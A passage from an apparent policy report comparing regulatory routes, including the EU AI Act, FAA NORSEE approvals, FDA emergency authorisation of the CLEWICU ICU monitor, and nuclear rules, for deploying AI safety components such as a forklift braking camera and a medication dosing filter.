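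The original provider can avoid the second duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many suppliers will probably say this in their terms, but that may not be enough. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* reports that, for classification, the Commission expects providers in its draft to describe exclusions "clearly, concretely and coherently" across all their materials. If authorities applied the same test here, a supplier that forbade medical use in its terms but advertised to hospitals would still have to cooperate.

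Article 25(4) does not require a written agreement from suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, such as the volunteers behind an image-processing library. This exception does not cover general-purpose AI models, so a company that publishes a language model's weights for anyone to download still needs an agreement with the vendor. It is unclear how a vendor would get one from a company with which it has no contact beyond the download. The vendor's own product is not exempt either, because the Act applies to open-source systems once someone places them on the market as high-risk.

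Article 25 starts to apply on the same dates as the other high-risk duties, but it will not apply to machinery, so the forklift camera's vendor will have to get whatever it needs from its suppliers by contract.

### Where the camera brake and the filter end up

The vendor of the camera brake can stage crossings in its own test hall without permission under the AI Act. To sell the camera as a kit, it must complete an assessment under machinery law, with a notified body unless a suitable harmonised standard covers the product. To try live braking before completing that assessment, it needs a country with an Article 60a framework. It cannot use the sandbox until the Machinery Regulation contains the AI requirements. Shadow mode is easier because a camera that only records arguably performs no safety function, but the vendor should confirm this with the authority.

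A forklift maker that builds in the same camera with a frozen model may have a much shorter route to market. If the truck needs no third-party assessment, then the camera is not high-risk and the manufacturer can assess the whole truck itself and sell it. The manufacturer must still show that the brake meets the general machinery requirements. But the AI-specific duties would not apply, even after August 2028, although the brake protects the same people in the same way.

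A dosing filter that uses a patient's weight and kidney function is probably a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body. Before that assessment, its vendor cannot sell it or supply it free for a pilot on one ward. The vendor can apply to a sandbox once the country has one, or run a test under Article 60 of the AI Act for up to a year. The rules on medical-device studies also apply in either case. From August 2028, the notified body will also check the filter against the AI Act's requirements, unless the same version was already lawfully on the market.

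The simpler filter, which compares answers with a general table of dose limits, may be neither a medical device nor high-risk. If so, the hospital needs none of these routes. It could start using the filter without a conformity assessment, and it would decide whether to test the filter first.

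## Limited-release permissions in aviation, medicine and nuclear power

The EU's testing routes mainly limit how long a vendor may test an unfinished system. Some regulators elsewhere limit what people may use a product for, and accept less evidence in return. Perhaps the clearest rule of this kind is in American aviation, and it began with a small cockpit gauge.

### The angle-of-attack gauge

The angle of attack is the angle at which a wing meets the oncoming air. If it gets too steep, the wing stalls, so a gauge that shows the angle can help a pilot avoid losing control. Manufacturers asked the FAA for a quicker way to get such gauges approved for light aircraft, where no rule required them.

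*Approval of Non-Required Angle of Attack (AoA) Indicator Systems* (Hempe and Seipel, 2014) describes how the FAA approved angle of attack indicators that aircraft were not required to have. The FAA used section 21.8(d) of the federal aviation regulations, which lets it approve aircraft parts by methods other than its standard ones. The manufacturer certified in a letter that its indicator met an ASTM standard and that the company had a suitable quality system. The FAA could rely on that letter without auditing the factory.

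In return, the FAA restricted the gauge:

- It had to stand alone, taking nothing from the aircraft's certified systems except electrical power.
- Neither a failure nor a wrong reading could affect the safety of the aircraft.
- It could not replace the stall warning, and its label had to say "Not for use as a primary instrument for flight."
- Pilots could take "no operational credit" for it, for example by flying slower approaches or planning on shorter landings.

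The ban on operational credit preserves the safety the gauge adds. A pilot who flies closer to a stall because the gauge shows some margin uses up that extra safety and now depends on the gauge. The gauge only displays its measurement, whereas MCAS on the 737 MAX acted on the same measurement.

### Optional equipment with minor failures

Two years later, the FAA's *Approval of Non-Required Safety Enhancing Equipment (NORSEE)* (2016) extended this approach to other optional equipment, such as traffic advisories and smoke detectors. The policy covers light aeroplanes and helicopters but not large airliners or drones. The applicant proposes an industry standard for the design, and the FAA can accept all or part of it, or add requirements.

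The safety evaluation assumes that the equipment will fail, however unlikely that is. The applicant must show that the effects would be no worse than minor, which the policy defines as having no safety effect on the aircraft and leaving the pilot able to cope. The FAA can accept less evidence because it doesn't need to know precisely how often equipment will fail if a failure would do almost no harm.

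Equipment whose failure effects are worse than minor must meet the ordinary system-safety rules. Even when the effects are minor, the approval covers only the equipment's design and production. An installation that involves a major change to the aircraft needs its own approval. The manufacturer must also report failures, malfunctions and defects.

The FAA had issued about a dozen approvals by the end of February 2019, according to Croft's *Seeing NORSEE Benefits*, an article in the FAA's own magazine. The approved products included USB chargers, tablet mounts and a two-inch display that showed the angle of attack and other information. A maker of sun visors got its first approval in six weeks, compared with 18 to 24 months for the usual certificate. The display's maker estimated that getting a product to market cost about 90% less, but would not promise a similar saving in time.

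Those figures show that the policy makes approval easier, but they don't show that it prevents accidents. The FAA recommended a database of units shipped and feedback from users "when practical", but such data could not show how many stalls the gauges had prevented. The early approvals were mostly for simple products. The policy lists autopilots as candidates, but Croft reports that autopilots controlling several axes did not qualify because installing one was a major change to the aircraft.

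### Would an AI warning tool qualify?

The 2016 policy does not exclude AI. A camera that warns a light-aircraft pilot about nearby traffic would be optional equipment, and traffic advisories are on the FAA's list. Because the evaluation assumes that the equipment fails, the applicant might not have to show how rarely it fails, which is the hardest thing to show for a neural network.

The applicant would still have difficulty finding a design standard the FAA would accept, because the industry's standard for machine learning in aircraft is still a draft. The policy also calls for a more robust evaluation of complex systems and "unproven new technology". The applicant also has to consider what happens if the tool gives misleading information, as well as if it gives none. If the tool reports an aircraft that isn't there, the pilot may turn to avoid it and head towards a real one.

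The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* supports starting with functions whose failure would be minor and using that experience for more critical ones. But it says existing software guidance is inadequate for trained models. The FAA is handling AI avionics through papers written for each project. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA is likewise moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

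PilotEye, a real product of this type, took the harder route. Its cameras and neural network look for other aircraft, including gliders that transmit no position signal. AOPA, the American pilots' association, describes it as a backup to existing traffic-avoidance systems. Even so, AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) reported that PilotEye's developers were seeking certification at assurance level C, for functions whose failure could have major effects. They had completed two of four audits and expected to finish by the end of 2025. The founder of Avidyne, one of the companies behind PilotEye, warned in Aerospace Testing International that the system's novelty put an earlier target date at risk.

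A simple AI warning light could therefore qualify under the 2016 policy, but it is doubtful that a capable traffic detector would. A pilot who trusts the detector may spend less time looking out of the window when its display is empty, in which case a missed aircraft is no longer a minor failure.

### Investigational use of medical devices

In the United States, the FDA's investigational device rules (Part 812) allow a manufacturer to use an unapproved medical device on patients in a study. If the device poses a significant risk, both the FDA and an ethics committee must approve the study. For other devices, the ethics committee's approval is usually enough. Patients normally give informed consent, and the manufacturer may not promote the device as safe or effective or charge more than its costs.

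These rules define "significant risk" partly by how important the device's function is. A device can qualify if its use is of substantial importance in treating disease or preventing harm to health and it could also seriously endanger the patient. A dosing filter could qualify even if it only displayed warnings. Under the aviation policy, by contrast, only the effect of an equipment failure on the aircraft matters.

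A study suits a component with incomplete validation, because the purpose of a study is to collect the missing evidence. But it doesn't help a vendor that wants to sell the product in the meantime.

### An AI monitor in the COVID-19 emergency

Under section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can authorise an unapproved product in a declared emergency. The evidence only has to make it reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" and that its benefits outweigh its risks. There must also be no adequate, approved and available alternative.

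On 26 May 2020, the FDA authorised CLEWICU, software from CLEW Medical that monitors intensive-care patients' records for signs of deterioration (FDA, 2020). One of its two machine-learned models predicted whether a patient would need a breathing tube within eight hours. The other predicted haemodynamic instability, meaning a need for drugs to support the circulation.

CLEW Medical had trained the models on records from two hospitals in Massachusetts and tested them on records from two others. None of the training or test patients had COVID-19, as FDA's *Fact Sheet for Healthcare Providers* (2020) told clinicians. The fact sheet gave these results:

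| Model | Share of events caught | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Need for a breathing tube | 53.7% | 4.7% |
| Haemodynamic instability | 56.9% | 18.5% |

The breathing model therefore raised about 20 false alerts for every true one and missed 46% of events. The earlier formula for over-reliance implies that patients would be worse off if staff began overlooking the events the model misses a little more than twice as often as before.

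The FDA's conditions addressed that risk. Hospitals had to use CLEWICU alongside normal monitoring, train the staff who used it, give fact sheets to clinicians and patients, and report adverse events. The company could not advertise the software as safe or effective, and needed the FDA's agreement to change it.

Other parts of the authorisation were looser. The FDA waived its quality-system rules and did not require the usual reports of corrections and removals. It also let hospitals use the software on adults without COVID-19, because restricting it to infected patients would not have been feasible.

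A week after the authorisation, the company asked to revise its published performance figures because the validation testing had been corrected. Zuckerman (2020) approved the new tables for the FDA on 30 June. The episode is a good reason to require a change procedure even in an emergency, since clinicians were relying on those figures to judge the alerts.

In September, the FDA authorised a second tool for predicting deterioration, COViage. FDA (2020) limited its use to adult hospital patients with confirmed COVID-19, a narrower group than CLEWICU's. CLEWICU's authorisation did not prevent COViage's, because CLEWICU was not an approved alternative.

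### What happened to CLEWICU afterwards

CLEW Medical had applied for ordinary clearance before it received the emergency authorisation. According to an FDA record, the agency received the application on 18 March 2020 and granted clearance on 9 January 2021. The emergency route therefore put the software into use about seven and a half months earlier.

The clearance covered the prediction of haemodynamic instability and a new index for patients at low risk, but not the breathing model. The FDA's documents give no reason for the omission, so it does not show that the model had failed a test.

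In January 2024, the FDA cleared a version for all critical-care areas, along with a predetermined change control plan for retraining (FDA, 2024). The instability model's target was to catch 60% of events, with at least 10% of its alerts correct. On one set of past records, it caught 63% of events and 12% of its alerts were correct. On a second set, it caught 69% and 10% of its alerts were correct.

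Those numbers are not much better than the emergency ones, and a direct comparison is unreliable because the patients were different. The ordinary route did add other safeguards, requiring the company to meet targets set in advance, follow the quality-system rules and develop the software under IEC 62304. But even for full clearance, the validation used old records and did not test whether patients recovered more often, which is what matters most to them.

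The emergency permission also lasted much longer than the public health emergency, which expired in May 2023. FDA's *Other Medical Device EUAs* explains that existing device authorisations stayed in effect after that date. FDA's *FAQs Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) Medical Devices During COVID-19 Pandemic* adds that the FDA can revoke an authorisation early to protect public health.

The legal basis for the device authorisations ends on 26 December 2026, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *Public Inspection* (2026). After that, manufacturers need approval through the standard routes (Goodwin, *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations*, 2026). The legal basis for emergency use of CLEWICU's breathing model will by then have lasted six years and seven months. A fixed expiry date for each authorisation would have forced someone to review the evidence sooner.

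### Enforcement discretion and newer pilots

Enforcement discretion means the FDA chooses not to enforce a requirement against certain products. The requirement remains law, and the FDA can later decide to enforce it. In March 2020, for example, the FDA let makers of remote patient monitors make limited changes, such as adapting the devices for home use, without the usual new application, provided the changes did not create undue risk. The FDA lists November 2023 as the end date for such pandemic policies.

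The FDA has since used enforcement discretion more deliberately. In December 2025, it announced TEMPO, a pilot for digital devices that help manage chronic conditions. Selected manufacturers can ask the FDA not to enforce some approval requirements while they collect data on how the devices perform in real use. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support to extend discretion to some software that gives clinicians a single recommendation, provided they can review the basis for it.

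The dosing filter might benefit from the January policy if it showed a pharmacist the suspicious dose and the limit it had applied. A filter that silently blocked an answer would give the clinician nothing to review. A vendor relying on the FDA's enforcement discretion has no certificate to show a hospital, only the agency's statement that it does not intend to act.

### Britain's AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, launched the AI Airlock in 2024. In this sandbox, manufacturers, regulators and health-service experts work out how to produce evidence for difficult AI products. The first group of products, announced that December, included SmartGuideline, which resembles the hospital's chat assistant and uses a language model to answer clinicians' questions from vetted medical guidance.

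The Airlock does not give manufacturers permission to sell a product. Products in it must still meet the medical-device rules, and testing them on patients requires the same approvals as any other such study. The Airlock might help the filter's vendor improve its test plan by agreeing with the MHRA on how to measure missed overdoses.

### Nuclear power

Section 50.59 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) regulations lets American nuclear plants make some changes without the NRC's prior approval. The plant must show, among other things, that the change causes no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident and creates no new type of accident. This test resembles the FAA's test for minor failures. An AI tool that searches maintenance records could pass easily, but one that can trip a reactor probably could not. An AI part bought for a safety role would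 also need commercial-grade dedication.

In September 2024, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It sorts uses of AI by the consequences of failure and by how autonomous the AI is. The regulators want developers to keep using established nuclear engineering principles, such as redundancy and separation. They also want human oversight, monitoring throughout the system's life and a safety case that covers the whole system.

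The regulators' main difficulty is that engineers have no established way to calculate how often an AI component will fail. Their paper sets no numerical claim limit like the tenfold cap in process plants. In practice, an operator would struggle to justify claiming much safety credit for the component, and would have to show that conventional equipment or people could contain its failures.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Environment Agency had reached a similar position in a pilot sandbox, whose findings they published in 2023. They worked with industry on two proposed uses of AI, assessing a plant's structural condition and guiding robots in confined spaces. They favoured introducing AI gradually, starting where failure would have minor consequences, and designing the surrounding system so that safety did not depend on the AI alone. Taking part in the sandbox did not give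 anyone permission to install either system.

Deployment in nuclear power has started with tasks further from reactor control. In November 2024, the operator of California's Diablo Canyon plant announced a generative AI system that helps staff search technical documents. A poor search result can still contribute to a bad decision, but an engineer can check the document before acting on it.

### The permissions compared

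| Arrangement | Why less evidence is acceptable | Main limits | Does it allow sale or normal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA optional equipment policy | A failure has only minor effects | No replacement of required systems, no operational credit | Yes, if the installation is also allowed |
| FDA investigational use | The study will produce the evidence | Study plan, ethics review, usually consent | No, only use in the study |
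| FDA emergency authorisation | Serious need and no adequate alternative | Stated use, training, reporting | Yes, while the authorisation lasts |
| FDA enforcement discretion | The FDA considers the risk acceptable | Terms of the particular policy | Yes, while the FDA chooses not to act |
| MHRA AI Airlock | The project is working out what evidence to require | Agreed project | No |
| NRC section 50.59 | The change adds no more than minimal risk | No new type of accident | Yes, at that plant |

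In most arrangements that allow normal use, a failure does little damage, people can manage without the tool, the operator can withdraw it, and someone reports problems. Emergency authorisation is the exception, because the need is serious enough to outweigh some of the missing evidence.

### When the tool exists to prevent severe harm

The forklift's buzzer fits this pattern from its first day of use, because if it fails to sound, the warehouse is no worse off than it was without the buzzer. The live brake fits only if a limiter makes it brake gently enough when it stops the forklift for no reason.

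A tool's failure can come to do more harm even if the tool itself doesn't change. In the original example, before any barrier or new lamps, drivers failed to react at one crossing in ten and the truck had 0.02 collisions a year. Suppose drivers come to rely on the camera and fail to react at three crossings in ten. While the camera works, it prevents nine collisions in ten, so the rate falls to 0.006. If the camera then fails without anyone noticing, the rate rises to 0.06, three times what it was before the warehouse bought the camera.

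A regulator would have been right to call the camera's silent failure minor on the first day, when drivers still checked for themselves, but not a year later. The better the camera works, the less reason drivers have to keep checking, so good performance can remove the condition that justified the light approval.

The FAA's ban on operational credit deals with part of this problem. A warehouse could adopt the same rule by not using the camera as a reason to raise the speed limit, remove barriers or cut training. This would restrict managers' decisions but have much less effect on where a tired driver looks.

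Optional use also offers limited reassurance, because the camera may not stay optional. If good evidence of its benefit accumulates, Britain's duty to reduce risk may oblige the employer to keep it. The warehouse would then need the evidence that the light approval let it postpone.

Reversibility has a similar weakness. A hospital can switch off a dosing filter in a minute, but that does not undo an overdose or restore a pharmacist's lost habit of checking every dose.

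Adverse-event reporting works worst for the most important failures. A patient's illness can hide a missed alert, just as it can hide a missed overdose. An adverse-event system could therefore receive few reports about CLEWICU's breathing model, even though the model missed nearly half of the cases it was meant to detect.

A regulator could still grant a light permission for a tool used where harm could be severe, provided the permission let people use the tool but not rely on it. The safety case could not take credit for the camera, for example, as under the FAA's rule. If drivers began to brake later or less often, the permission should lapse until the vendor had validated the camera for this larger role.
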